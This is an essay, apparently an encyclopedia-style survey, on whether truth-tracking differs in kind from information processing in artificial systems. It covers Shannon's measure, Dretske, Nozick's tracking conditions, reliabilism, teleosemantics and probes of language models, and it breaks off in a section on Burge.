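# Whether truth-tracking differs in kind from information processing in artificial systems

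## Information, truth-tracking and what a difference in kind would be

Truth-tracking is a term from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. A state of a person or device tracks the truth of a claim when the state would be present if the claim were true and absent if it were false. Information processing is much broader and covers anything that takes in signals and transforms them, from a telephone exchange to a brain. A thermostat that switches on the heating at 18 degrees processes information about the room. A person who shivers and concludes that the room is cold seems to do more than that, by getting something right. Philosophers disagree about whether getting something right is really more than processing information, and those who think it is disagree about whether a better thermostat would do it too.

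Five answers have serious defenders. The first is that truth-tracking is information processing with a suitable connection to the facts. The second adds that a state can be true or false only if it has a function, something it is for. The third distinguishes truth-tracking by belief, which aims at truth, unlike supposing and imagining. The fourth requires a thinker who can give reasons and recognise a mistake as a mistake, and the fifth requires consciousness, or a kind of insight that no computation has. These answers are hard to compare partly because "information" has several meanings, and the most exact of them has nothing to do with truth.

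### Shannon's measure

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how much a telegraph or telephone line can transmit. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), he set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". That problem is to design a line that can transmit whichever message the sender picks from a set of possible messages.

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty between two equally likely alternatives. Write H(x) for the uncertainty about what the source sent, and H_y(x) for the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the receiver has the signal y. The information that gets through is the difference:

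R = H(x) − H_y(x)

Later writers call this quantity mutual information. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, because the receiver is left with an average uncertainty of 0.081 bits about each digit sent. Subtracting only the ten errors would give 990 bits, which is too high because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise were so heavy that the output had no connection with the input, the same method would give 500 bits a second, since half the digits would still be right by chance, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin for each one.

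Now take a room that is cold on half of all mornings, and a reporter who announces "cold" or "not cold" and is right 90 percent of the time, whichever is the case. Before the announcement the listener's uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards it is

H_y(x) = −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

so the announcement carries about 0.53 bits. A second reporter is wrong 90 percent of the time. On hearing "cold" from this one, the listener should put the chance of a cold room at 0.1 instead of 0.9. The formula then adds the same two terms in the opposite order, and the answer is again 0.53 bits. A reporter who is wrong every single morning carries a full bit, as much as one who is never wrong. The one who carries nothing is the reporter who is right half the time.

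This is not a defect in the measure. Shannon distinguishes noise, which varies unpredictably, from distortion, which always changes a given signal in the same way. The receiver can undo distortion as long as no two signals come out alike. Likewise, a listener who knows that the second reporter tends to be wrong can reverse each announcement and do as well as with the first. The bits measure how closely the announcements correlate with the mornings, but whether an announcement is true also depends on what "cold" means, which the formula does not include. If information processing were only what Shannon measured, the difference between it and getting things right would be easy to establish and not very interesting, since no number of bits could distinguish a reporter who is always right from one who is always wrong.

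### Natural information and content

Defenders of an informational account of truth-tracking use a richer notion, natural information, which is what a state indicates about the world because the two are reliably connected. The philosopher Paul Grice observed in 1957 that smoke means fire in one sense and the word "fire" means fire in another. Dretske builds on this contrast in *Epistemology and Information*. Twenty rings in a tree stump indicate that the tree is twenty years old, and they did so before anyone thought of counting them. People could agree to change what the word "smoke" means, but that wouldn't change what smoke indicates.

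Content is what a state presents as being so, and unlike information, it can be false. The sentence "She has the measles" keeps its meaning when the child is well, but it is then false. By contrast, Dretske argues that if she does not have the measles, her red spots never meant measles in Grice's natural sense, and perhaps indicate only that she has eaten too many sweets. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat the capacity for error as what separates a representation from a mere effect of some cause. Theories of function try to explain how a physical state could acquire this capacity, and so misrepresent.

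The height of the column in a mercury thermometer carries natural information about the temperature. The figure beside it, 20 degrees, is content, which the thermometer has because people printed the scale and read it. The same distinction applies to the two reporters. Their announcements are equally good evidence about the mornings, but one reporter is mostly right and the other mostly wrong because the content of their announcements differs.

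### Must information be true?

Some philosophers hold that false information is not information at all. Dretske appeals to ordinary usage: travellers who are told only falsehoods at an information booth leave with beliefs about the trains but no information about them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives a stricter, formal definition, on which a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal and what the receiver already knows, the probability of its being so is 1. False information therefore does not count as a kind of information. Dretske requires a probability of 1 because a lower threshold would break the link between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls does not know that it is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have the information that it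 is.

Luciano Floridi, who did much to establish the philosophy of information as a field, defines information as data that are well-formed, meaningful and true (*In Defence of the Veridical Nature of Semantic Information*, 2007). One of his arguments concerns the last surviving manuscript of an ancient work. Burning it or shuffling its letters destroys information. If a copyist instead replaces a true sentence about a philosopher's death with a false one, surely something is lost too, yet the page would hold as much information as before under a definition that counts true and false sentences alike.

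Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information Without Truth*, reply that "loss" is ambiguous. The total may stay the same while the particular information in the manuscript is gone, and what replaces it is less useful to anyone seeking knowledge. As for the duck, "false information" may work like "false proposition", and a false proposition is still a proposition. Their positive case starts with a child who rings a doorbell and runs away. The ring still made a visitor more likely than silence would have, which is why people go to the door. On their account, a signal carries natural information about a thing whenever it raises the probability of that thing, even if the thing turns out not to be so, and animals rely on such imperfect correlations to survive. On content, they argue that psychologists and computer scientists routinely describe systems as processing false information, and that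 a theory forbidding this would imply that both sciences misunderstand their own subject.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Scarantino and Piccinini concede that a bell carries the natural information *that* a visitor is at the door only if one is. Their claim is about information *about* visitors, which they point out Dretske also allowed to come in degrees. Søe, in *A Floridian dilemma*, concludes that the dispute is verbal, because no disagreement survives when the word "information" is replaced with each side's definition. Floridi accepts that there is a wider class of meaningful content, some of it false, and his opponents accept that the true part is worth distinguishing. They use the word for different purposes, since Floridi needs something that can replace justification in the analysis of knowledge, while Scarantino and Piccinini want to describe what brains and computers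 process. *Does semantic information need to be truthful?* (2019) similarly concludes that information in general is neutral as to truth, but keeps true information as a subclass because how informative something is depends on its truth.

Søe's diagnosis matters for the larger question because it guards against inferring a difference in kind from a definition alone. If information must be true by definition, then a machine that works on false data is not processing information, but this tells us nothing about the machine itself. It is safer to use "natural information" for a reliable connection and "content" for something that could be false, and then to ask what a system has of each.

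### Nozick's conditions

The idea of tracking is due to the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who was looking for what turns a true belief into knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of a text of 1981, gives four conditions for a person S to know that p:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

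Condition 3 is usually called sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. Both concern only situations close to the actual one. Sensitivity depends on what S would believe if p were false and as little else as possible were different.

Adherence requires more than that p is true and S believes it. In Nozick's example, a man floats in a tank while operators stimulate his brain so that he believes he is floating in a tank. The belief is true, and it is sensitive because he would not have it outside the tank. But the operators could just as easily have given him some other belief in the tank, so he might not have believed he was there even though it was true. His belief therefore fails adherence, and he does not know where he is. Nozick says that a true belief "tracks the truth" when it meets both conditions.

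Condition 3 needs to hold fixed the method by which the belief is formed. Baumann (2008) restates this repair in *Is Knowledge Safe?* with Nozick's own example. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill or dead, the family would have told her he was fine, and she would have believed it. Without the repair, condition 3 implies that she doesn't know he is well, even though she can see that he is. With the repair, she meets the condition, because if he had been unwell and she had *looked* at him, she would not have thought him well. The conditions remain useful as a definition of tracking, although philosophers have raised other objections to them as an account of knowledge.

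The conditions for truth-tracking apply to a thermometer if "reads" replaces "believes". A working thermometer in a room at 20 degrees truly reads 20, and would not have read 20 if the room had been at some other temperature. If the room had been at 20 an hour later, or with the lamp on, the thermometer would still have read 20. Dretske makes the related point that his thermometer carries information about his own room but none about a neighbour's at the same temperature, because only his own room could have changed the reading.

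A second thermometer in the same room got stuck years ago at a reading of 20. Its reading is equally true, and it passes the test of adherence, since it would read 20 whenever the room was at 20. But it lacks sensitivity, because it would still read 20 if the room were freezing. An observer cannot tell the two thermometers apart from a single reading, because the difference lies in what they would have read at other temperatures.

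For the same reason, tracking and mutual information can each occur without the other. The reporter who is wrong every morning carries a full bit of information about whether it is cold, but he doesn't track it, since he would say "cold" precisely if it were not. Conversely, if a room is so well regulated that its temperature never leaves 20 degrees, no instrument can carry information about that temperature, because by Shannon's formula a source with only one possible message has no uncertainty to remove. A working thermometer on the wall still tracks the temperature, because it would read lower if the room were colder.

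The argument starts with the change from "believes" to "reads". All parties can agree that the working thermometer passes, but they disagree over whether a reading that passes has everything a person's belief has or only part of it.

### Four senses of "in kind"

Two things differ in kind if increasing or improving one would not turn it into the other. A more accurate thermometer differs from a less accurate one only in degree. Philosophers who say that truth-tracking differs in kind from information processing may be making any of four claims.

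The claim that truth-tracking differs in kind may concern the inner process. A printed multiplication table and a child who multiplies can give the same answers in very different ways. The view that human insight exceeds anything a computation can do requires a difference of this sort, and so does the view that belief aims at truth because the mind regulates its beliefs in a special way.

The difference may instead concern a system's relation to the world. If the working thermometer is sealed in a flask kept at 20 degrees and hung in the room, its mechanism is unchanged, but its reading no longer depends on the room's temperature. On the informational view, the distinction consists entirely in this relation. The view that states must have functions also relies on a relation to the world, but a historical one, to the selection, learning or design that gave the state its function. Because a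 state can fail to perform its function, this view also introduces a modest standard of success.

Two other positions base the difference on standards. The same pen stroke may be a doodle or a signature on a contract, and only the signature can be invalid, but examining the ink cannot show which it is. On the first position, belief is by its nature correct only when true, so a belief can be criticized in a way that a mere state of a mechanism cannot. On the second, truth-tracking requires answering to reasons, so the difference lies in the practice of justifying what one says and being open to challenge, which the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the "space of reasons".

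Finally, the claim may concern consciousness. The person in the cold room feels cold, while the thermostat presumably feels nothing. Some hold that nothing could grasp a truth without experience. Even Dretske, who defends an informational theory, writes that information can exist without conscious beings but knowledge cannot.

Truth-tracking could differ in kind from information processing in one of these senses but not in another. A machine might go through the same process as a person and have the same relation to the facts, yet not be the kind of thing that owes anyone a justification. Laboratory evidence can show a good deal about a system's processes and its relation to the world, but it bears on which standards apply to the system, and on whether it is conscious, only when combined with a philosophical premise.

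### Language models, activations and probes

Much of that evidence comes from language models, the systems behind conversational programs such as ChatGPT. As Millière and Buckner explain, a language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections whose numerical weights are adjusted in training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a body of text that often contains trillions of words. After "To be or not to", for example, it should give "be" a high probability. The pretrained model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training adjusts it further using sample conversations, human rankings of its responses and, for some tasks, automatic checks of its answers.

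A trained model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the numerical states of its units, change with each input. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations alone, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on sentences it was not trained on, the activations carry information about that property. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers alter the activations and check whether the output changes to match. Millière and Buckner add that even a matching change does not establish that the activations can be correct or incorrect about anything.

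A probe detects natural information, but showing that a network's internal states have content requires a further argument. The example of the two reporters shows why this matters when the property is truth. A probe trained to sort true statements from false ones would do just as well on a network whose internal states marked true statements as false and false ones as true, because the classifier learns whichever pairing of states and labels works.

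## The view that truth-tracking is information processing suitably connected to the facts

The working thermometer meets both of Nozick's conditions, and some philosophers think that a person who finds the room cold does the same thing with a far more complex mechanism. On their view, tracking differs from mere signal processing only in how the processing connects with the facts, and it requires no special inner process. This is called the continuity view because it puts thermometers, frogs and physicists on a single scale. Its defenders have to say what the connection is, and Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) gives the strictest answer.

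### Information as a cause of belief

For Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal and the receiver's prior knowledge together give that fact a probability of 1. The prior knowledge alone must leave the probability below 1, since otherwise the signal would add nothing. For example, a chess player who learns that her opponent's knight is not on one square may learn that it is on another, if she knows that other pieces occupy the remaining squares it could have reached. A spectator who doesn't know this learns less from the same message.

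Dretske gives two more reasons, besides the bag of red and white balls, for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an object is red (at 0.91) and the information that it is round (also at 0.91), but not the information that it is red and round, because the probability of both can be lower than 0.9. Information would also be lost through repeated copying. If each copy in a chain is right with probability 0.91, a copy of a copy may be right about the original with a probability of only about 0.83, which is below the threshold even though each step meets it.

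Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. In his example, your friend has agreed to give three quick knocks, pause, and give three more. If that pattern makes you believe that your friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, you may be right, but you don't know, because the pattern that carries the information had no effect on you. The account deliberately leaves out reasons and justification so that a frog or a dog can know things. It covers only facts that one can perceive and that could have been otherwise.

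Whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on what caused that belief, not on the believer's general record. In Dretske's example, a gullible man will believe anyone who says there are elephants in the garden, but he still knows they are there when he sees them.

On this account, people differ from instruments in how they process, encode and use information. Dretske writes that "it is our degree of intentionality" that sets us apart, where intentionality means a state's being about something. Within information processing, he does distinguish recognising something from passing on all the information received. To recognise a letter A, a computer has to discard its size, slant and colour, so that many different inputs produce the same internal state. A machine that passed on everything would recognise nothing. This is a difference in the inner process, but pattern-recognition programs can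 already discard information in this way.

### How strong the connection must be

In *Probability and information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes argues that Dretske's definition of information is too strict. Every real particle counter misses some particles and sometimes clicks when none has arrived. By Dretske's definition, its clicks would then carry no information that a particle had arrived, which Suppes finds absurd. He is also untroubled by the copying argument, because everyone expects information to decay as it is passed along.

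Dretske answers that every calculation of probability holds some conditions fixed. The spring in a pressure gauge could turn to putty, but engineers ignore this when they work out what information the gauge can transmit, much as people call a refrigerator empty despite the air in it. He admits that the choice of fixed conditions is partly pragmatic. His answer works for broken springs and malicious demons, but less well for the ordinary scatter in a working instrument's readings, which physicists measure and report instead of ignoring. Most artificial systems also make some errors even when nothing is broken.

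Other versions of the continuity view allow for error from the start. David Armstrong compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) recounts. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, based a theory of justification on reliability. Goldman argues that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs because they often lead to error, while good reasoning, memory and ordinary perception produce justified ones because their results are mostly true. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if it is false, and even if the believer has forgotten the evidence and could not defend it. People already reason this way about machines. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of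 proteins, has made more than 200 million predictions, and a high proportion of those that biologists can compare with data are very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that this record justifies us in believing its next prediction.

Sherrilyn Roush keeps Nozick's two conditions but replaces "would" with probabilities. In Roush (2017), in *The Difference between Knowledge and Understanding*, they are:

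P(S believes p | p) > t  (adherence)

P(S does not believe p | not-p) > s  (sensitivity)

Roush sets both thresholds high, using 95 percent for each in her worked example. The conditions do not require thought or choice. She compares tracking to how pancreatic cells produce insulin when sugar is present and not when it is absent.

Suppose an answering system affirms 98 percent of the true statements put to it and 20 percent of the false ones. It passes the adherence condition, since 0.98 is above 0.95, but it fails the sensitivity condition because it withholds assent from only 80 percent of falsehoods. Whether a test reveals this failure depends on its mix of true and false statements. If 950 of 1,000 statements are true, the system affirms 931 of the true ones and rejects 40 of the 50 false ones, which makes 971 right answers. The table shows how the system's results change with the mix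 and compares them with those of a second system that affirms everything.

| True statements in 1,000 | Right answers | Share of its affirmations that are true | Right answers from always saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 97.1% | 98.9% | 95% |
| 500 | 89.0% | 83.1% | 50% |
| 50 | 80.9% | 20.5% | 5% |

On the mostly true test, the system looks excellent but is barely better than one that ignores the statements. Roush's two probabilities don't change from row to row, because she calculates one among truths only and the other among falsehoods. But they are averages over many statements, whereas her conditions apply to one proposition at a time, so a system with these averages might track some matters perfectly and others not at all.

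Roush argues that tracking is valuable because it keeps working when circumstances change. She describes a game in which nature makes a proposition true or false, and the player gains by believing it when it is true and not believing it when it is false. She argues that tracking is the only general rule for playing this game that is evolutionarily stable, so players who follow any other rule lose out to trackers in the long run.

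### Beliefs for thermostats

Goldman and Roush write about beliefs, and a critic may object that a thermostat has none. The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that a thermostat does have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict the machine's behavior or repair it.

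On McCarthy's account, a simple thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also gives it one goal, that the room should be OK, but no opinions about the weather or its own beliefs. He admits that the claim is partly a provocation and that nobody needs it to understand a thermostat, but the same three beliefs describe thermostats that work in many different ways. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, yet it is hard to find any beliefs to ascribe to it, so complexity is not the criterion. The thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold" either, because the words belong to the people describing it. McCarthy would even say that a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut still knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so may help someone repair it.

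Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, built a general theory on the same practice. Taking the intentional stance, as he called it, means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. In his view, anything we can predict well and extensively this way has beliefs, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them. In *True Believers* (1981), he starts with a simple thermostat that could just as well control something other than a room's temperature, then imagines giving it more senses and more ways of acting. With each addition, the device has fewer other possible uses and its states become more definitely about rooms and heating, but there is no point at which it suddenly acquires a real representation of the world.

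Gradualism of this kind suits the continuity view because it makes the difference between "reads" and "believes" one of degree. But it also means that a very simple device has hardly any definite beliefs. If the same thermostat could control a boiler or a fish tank, its state may be about the room, the tank or only the bending of its own metal strip, and a statistical connection with the room does not determine which. Dretske had a related difficulty with false belief, since information in his sense is never false. His solution was that brain structures acquire the role of carrying certain information during learning.

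### Barns, theorems and maple trees

Most objections in the literature target tracking and reliability as theories of knowledge or justification. The best-known case against Nozick comes from Saul Kripke's *Nozick on Knowledge*, in which a woman looks at a red barn in a district that also has fake barns. The fakes come in other colours but cannot be red. She believes that there is a red barn in front of her, and she would not have believed it if there had been no red barn. She also believes that there is a barn, but if there had been no barn, a white fake might have stood there and she would have taken it for a barn. By Nozick's conditions, she knows that there is a red barn but not that there is a barn.

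One reply, in *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief*, is that the reasons for a belief must be sensitive, meaning that they would not have been there if the belief were false. The woman's reason is the look of a red barn, which no fake could have produced, so she knows both that there is a red barn and that there is a barn. Dretske's definition of information avoids the puzzle without modification, since whatever makes it certain that there is a red barn also makes it certain that there is a barn. Roush adds a rule that people know whatever follows logically from what they know.

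Weatherson (2006) argues in *Tracking the Evidence* that Roush's rule makes knowledge much too easy. Suppose a card player can see exactly which five cards she holds, and also has an unrelated true belief that she would keep whatever happened. Take the joint claim that she has these five cards and that the unrelated belief is true. Any particular hand is so improbable that, if the joint claim were false, this would almost certainly be because she had been dealt a different hand, and then she would not believe the claim. She therefore tracks the joint claim, so by Roush's rule she knows both halves, including the belief she would have held regardless. Weatherson suggests that Roush might avoid this problem by letting only perceptual beliefs count as known through tracking, which would bring her view close to Dretske's restriction.

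Kripke's case is a serious objection to the view that knowledge is tracking, but it is much less of a problem for an account of tracking alone. The woman's belief about red barns varies with the red barns, but her belief about barns does not vary with the barns. A theory of tracking can accept this without absurdity, since a belief can track the truth of a claim even when beliefs about the claim's consequences do not track theirs.

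Necessary truths cause a different problem. Sensitivity depends on what a system would believe if the proposition were false, and there is no situation in which 7 + 5 is not 12. Anyone who believes that it is 12 therefore meets the sensitivity condition trivially, whatever their grounds, and anyone who would keep believing it if circumstances were slightly different meets the adherence condition too. Goldman gives the example of Nelson, who arrives at a very complex mathematical truth by confused reasoning. Nelson's belief isn't justified, even though it could not have been false. Dretske excludes such cases because a necessary truth has a probability of 1 before any signal arrives, so no signal can carry the information that it is true. This omission is awkward in a theory of what artificial systems do, because some of them prove mathematical theorems. Beisbart cites AlphaGeometry, which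 proves difficult theorems in Euclidean geometry.

Goldman's approach works better here, because he assesses the process that produced the belief, and confused reasoning usually gives wrong results. A working calculator and one whose display is stuck at 12 both give the right answer to 7 + 5, but only the working one would show 13 for 7 + 6. The facts of arithmetic can't vary, but the working calculator's answers vary correctly with the questions. Anyone using this test has to decide which other questions count.

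Every theory based on reliability has trouble with a decision of this sort, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it their main objection. In their paper *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. Only a type of process can be reliable, and this single event belongs to countless types. It is a case of seeing, which is fairly reliable, and of judging a tree by the look of maple leaves, which is more reliable. It is also a case of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (here, a pane of glass), which is usually very unreliable. Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists say in general which type counts, their theory has no consequences for any particular belief. Goldman had seen the difficulty himself, since a type narrow enough to occur only once is either perfectly reliable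 or perfectly unreliable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Juan Comesaña argues that rival theories have the same problem, since they require a justified belief to be based on good evidence and so must say what "based on" means. Erik Olsson appeals to how ordinary people classify things. Psychologists have found that people overwhelmingly choose the same word of middling generality for a thing, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador", and a later experiment found similar agreement about how characters in short film clips had reached their beliefs. Jack Lyons takes the relevant type from psychology. He defines it as the complete algorithm that produced the belief, together with the values of anything that affects it in a lawlike way, such as the lighting.

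Lyons's reply is the most promising for artificial systems. People have no everyday vocabulary for what goes on in a neural network, but it runs some algorithm, which researchers can try to discover. Until they do, anyone who quotes a success rate faces the problem in practice. AlphaFold 2's record may be better for proteins much like those with known structures than for proteins unlike any of them, and the next protein may be of either kind. Likewise, the answering system's figures of 98 and 20 percent mean little until someone specifies which statements they cover.

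Laurence BonJour objects that reliability is not enough to justify a belief, even when nobody disputes how to measure it. His character Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a thing is possible. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most readers feel that he shouldn't believe it. Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by a mental list of processes they have found to be reliable, which doesn't include clairvoyance. This may explain the reaction, but it doesn't show that the reaction is mistaken. Lyons accepts that Norman's belief is unjustified and adds a requirement that the ability must have developed through learning and innate constraints, whereas Norman's seems to have come from nowhere. A trained network could perhaps meet that requirement, but anyone who thinks Norman's problem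 is that he can't give a reason will think the same of the network.

### Two identical networks

The strongest argument for locating the difference in a system's relation to the world compares two neural networks with the same weights. Each turns a stream of numbers into reports on the temperature of the same room. The first gets its numbers from a sensor on the wall, and the second gets them from the script of a radio play, which lists a made-up temperature for every minute. Today, by coincidence, the script matches the sensor throughout, so the networks go through the same activations and produce the same true reports. But if somebody had opened a window, only the first network's reports would have changed, so only the first network tracks the temperature.

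The networks would also respond in the same way to any other input they both received, so nothing inside them differs. Therefore no inner process, however sophisticated, is enough for tracking, and a researcher who examined only the weights and activations could not discover which network was tracking the room. Defenders of the continuity view conclude that truth-tracking is ordinary information processing with the right connection to the facts.

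The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. The duplicates show that the inner process isn't sufficient, but not that any process is enough once the cable is in place. If it were, a stone on the windowsill would qualify, since it also warms and cools with the room. Someone who holds that getting things right requires reasons or consciousness can agree that the second network lacks something and maintain that the first one does too.

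Epistemologists have an older pair of duplicates, which seems to show that justification depends on what happens inside the thinker. Suppose a demon gives people in another world the same experiences we have, but all of theirs are illusory. Their perception is unreliable, so simple reliabilism implies that their beliefs are unjustified. Yet they seem just as reasonable as we are. Comesaña replies that "reliable" can mean reliable in our world or reliable in theirs, and that their beliefs are justified in the first sense. Others say that the demon's victims are blameless but not justified. In any case, the two pairs are compatible, since how reasonable a thinker is could depend on what happens inside the thinker, while tracking depends on the connection to the facts.

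Timothy Williamson draws a different conclusion from such cases. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that knowing is itself a state of mind that a person can be in only if what they know is true. Two people whose brains match exactly can therefore be in different mental states, if one knows something that the other merely believes. Williamson also holds that a person's evidence is just what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, the demon's victims have less evidence than we do. Williamson would agree that the sensor makes a difference. But in the case of a thinker, he would count it as a difference in the thinker's mind, whereas on the continuity view the inner state is the same and only its connection to the facts differs.

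The two sides disagree about whether a state of mind can include its connection to the facts, and about whether knowing is made up of simpler parts. On the first point, Williamson argues that knowledge explains some actions better than true belief does. A burglar who knows there is a diamond in the house may search all night, while one who has only a true belief might give up after finding a misleading clue. This is a good reason to care about more than true belief, but Roush can also explain the burglar's persistence, because a belief that meets her adherence condition tends to survive small changes in circumstances. On the second point, the long series of counterexamples about barns, card players and maple trees supports Williamson, who takes the failure of so many analyses as a sign that knowledge has no such parts. The series is weaker evidence against the claim that tracking is a relation,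 since one can measure Roush's two probabilities for an instrument without a theory of knowledge. Measuring the two networks would not settle the matter, because both sides expect the same results, and Williamson's claim would apply to the first network only if it had a mind.

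## The view that a state must have a function before it can be true or false

A thermometer's reading is about temperature because people printed a scale on the glass. Brain states have no such scale, so something else must determine what they are about, and a reliable connection with the world is not enough to do so.

Suppose a state in a woman's brain becomes active when she sees a horse, and sometimes when she sees a cow on a dark night. We would naturally say that she then mistakes the cow for a horse. Suppose also that when the state is active, the probability that she is looking at a horse is 0.95, and the probability that she is looking at either a horse or a cow in the dark is 1. Dretske's definition of information requires a probability of 1, so the state carries only the information that one or the other is there. If a state means whatever it reliably indicates in this sense, then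 this one means "a horse, or a cow in the dark", and she made no mistake about the cow.

A lower threshold would not help, because "A or B" is always at least as probable as A. If a state means the condition it indicates best, the match can be improved by adding the causes of its apparent mistakes to its meaning, until no mistakes are left. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem. It also makes tracking trivial, because a state that means whatever sets it off is never active when its content is false, and so meets Nozick's sensitivity condition whatever it responds to.

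Fodor's own solution relies on an asymmetry. Cows set off the state only because they look like horses, so they would stop if horses did, but horses would still set it off if cows stopped. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate the idea with a mule painted to look like a zebra. The most likely reason for the asymmetry, though, is that the woman learned to recognise horses, and theories of function start from that kind of history.

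### Functions from learning and from selection

A heart has the function of pumping blood, even when it fails to. If a brain state can likewise have the function of indicating horses, then it can fail at this, and its failures are mistakes. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantic. They disagree about where the functions come from and which ones determine content.

Dretske first proposed, in 1981, that a state means what it carried information about while the person was learning the concept. A woman who learned to recognise horses by day could then be wrong if she later took a cow in the dark for a horse. Fodor objected that a cow in the dark would also have triggered the state during the learning period, if she had seen one, so even then the state indicated "a horse, or a cow in the dark". The same problem arises for a network that learns to recognise horses from daytime photographs,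 because the photographs may not determine whether it has learned to detect horses or large four-legged shapes.

In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer them. In the northern hemisphere the field points downwards as well as north, so the magnets guide the bacteria away from the surface water, whose oxygen is poisonous to them. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. One could say that the magnets misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water, or that their function is only to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, which they did correctly. Dretske thought that nothing about so simple a creature decides between these descriptions. When an animal can learn new signs of the same thing, that thing is a better candidate for what its state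 is meant to indicate, because the signs keep changing while the thing stays the same.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske traced a state's function to learning. Suppose a young bird gets sick after eating a poisonous orange butterfly and then avoids such butterflies. A state in the bird's brain already indicated that kind of butterfly. Learning connected the state to avoidance *because* of what it indicated, and for Dretske this gives the state the function of indicating such butterflies. When a harmless mimic triggers the state, the bird misrepresents the mimic. Training a neural network is similar, since it strengthens the connections from a unit whose activity helps produce the right output.

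Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander both use natural selection to determine a state's function, but they draw different conclusions about a frog or toad that snaps at both flies and lead pellets. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. Snapping and digesting helped the animal's ancestors only when they caught food, so the state means food and is false when a pellet causes it. Neander looks at what the state has the function of responding to. As Goldstein and Levinstein report, the toads that hunted best had states that fired at small, dark, moving objects, so this is what the states represent. A pellet is also small, dark and moving, so the toad makes no mistake about it. The toad would be mistaken if brain damage caused the same cells to fire at something large.

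Both accounts allow for error, but they differ on which snaps are errors. In the ponds where these animals evolved, food and small, dark, moving objects were nearly always the same things. A history of selection can distinguish two candidates for what a state means only if one sometimes occurred without the other, or if they contributed differently to success.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, assembling an atom-for-atom copy of him. This creature, Swampman, would greet Davidson's friends and go home to his house. But it has no history, so on theories that base functions on history, its brain states have no functions and it has no thoughts about anything. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, considers this by far the scariest threat to such theories.

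Millikan and Neander accept that the states of Swampman, a duplicate of Davidson created by chance, are neither true nor false. Neander points out that biologists classify animals by descent, so a cow assembled by lightning would not be a cow. The aim is to discover what representation is in real creatures, as chemists discovered what water is, and an imaginary case does not refute such a discovery. This reply is fair, but it creates a serious difficulty. Swampman would find Davidson's house as reliably as Davidson did, yet the theory has to explain their success differently.

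Other philosophers keep functions but don't base them on history. Timothy Schroeder derives functions from regulation, so that a state represents prey if some system in the animal would change the state whenever it failed to match the prey. Hundertmark replies with a dilemma. If whether the system would change the state depends on the animal's actual circumstances, its visual states lose their content when it is blindfolded, because nothing would then correct them. If it depends on normal circumstances, someone has to specify which circumstances are normal. The plausible answer is those in which the system evolved, or for which someone designed it, but that makes functions depend on history again.

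A network analogue of Swampman would arise if a random number generator produced, by coincidence, exactly the weights of a trained model. On the historical view, the random network's activations would have no content, even though every experiment on them would give the same results as on the trained model's. An ordinary copy of the trained model, by contrast, shares the original's history, because engineers copy the weights for what training made them do. Critics also object that nobody knows the history that is supposed to fix the content of a mental state. This objection has less force for networks, since their makers can record the training data and the objective.

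### Burge's line between perceiving and registering

Tyler Burge rejects the appeal to function altogether. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that biological function concerns what helps an organism survive and reproduce, which is different from accuracy. A rabbit that flees from a harmless shadow may be doing what evolution shaped it to do, and an accurate perception may be useless. Biologists can explain how the magnetic bacteria swim without calling any state true or false. Burge says that such organisms register their surroundings but represent nothing. By "register" he means that their states reliably covary with something and are useful for that reason.

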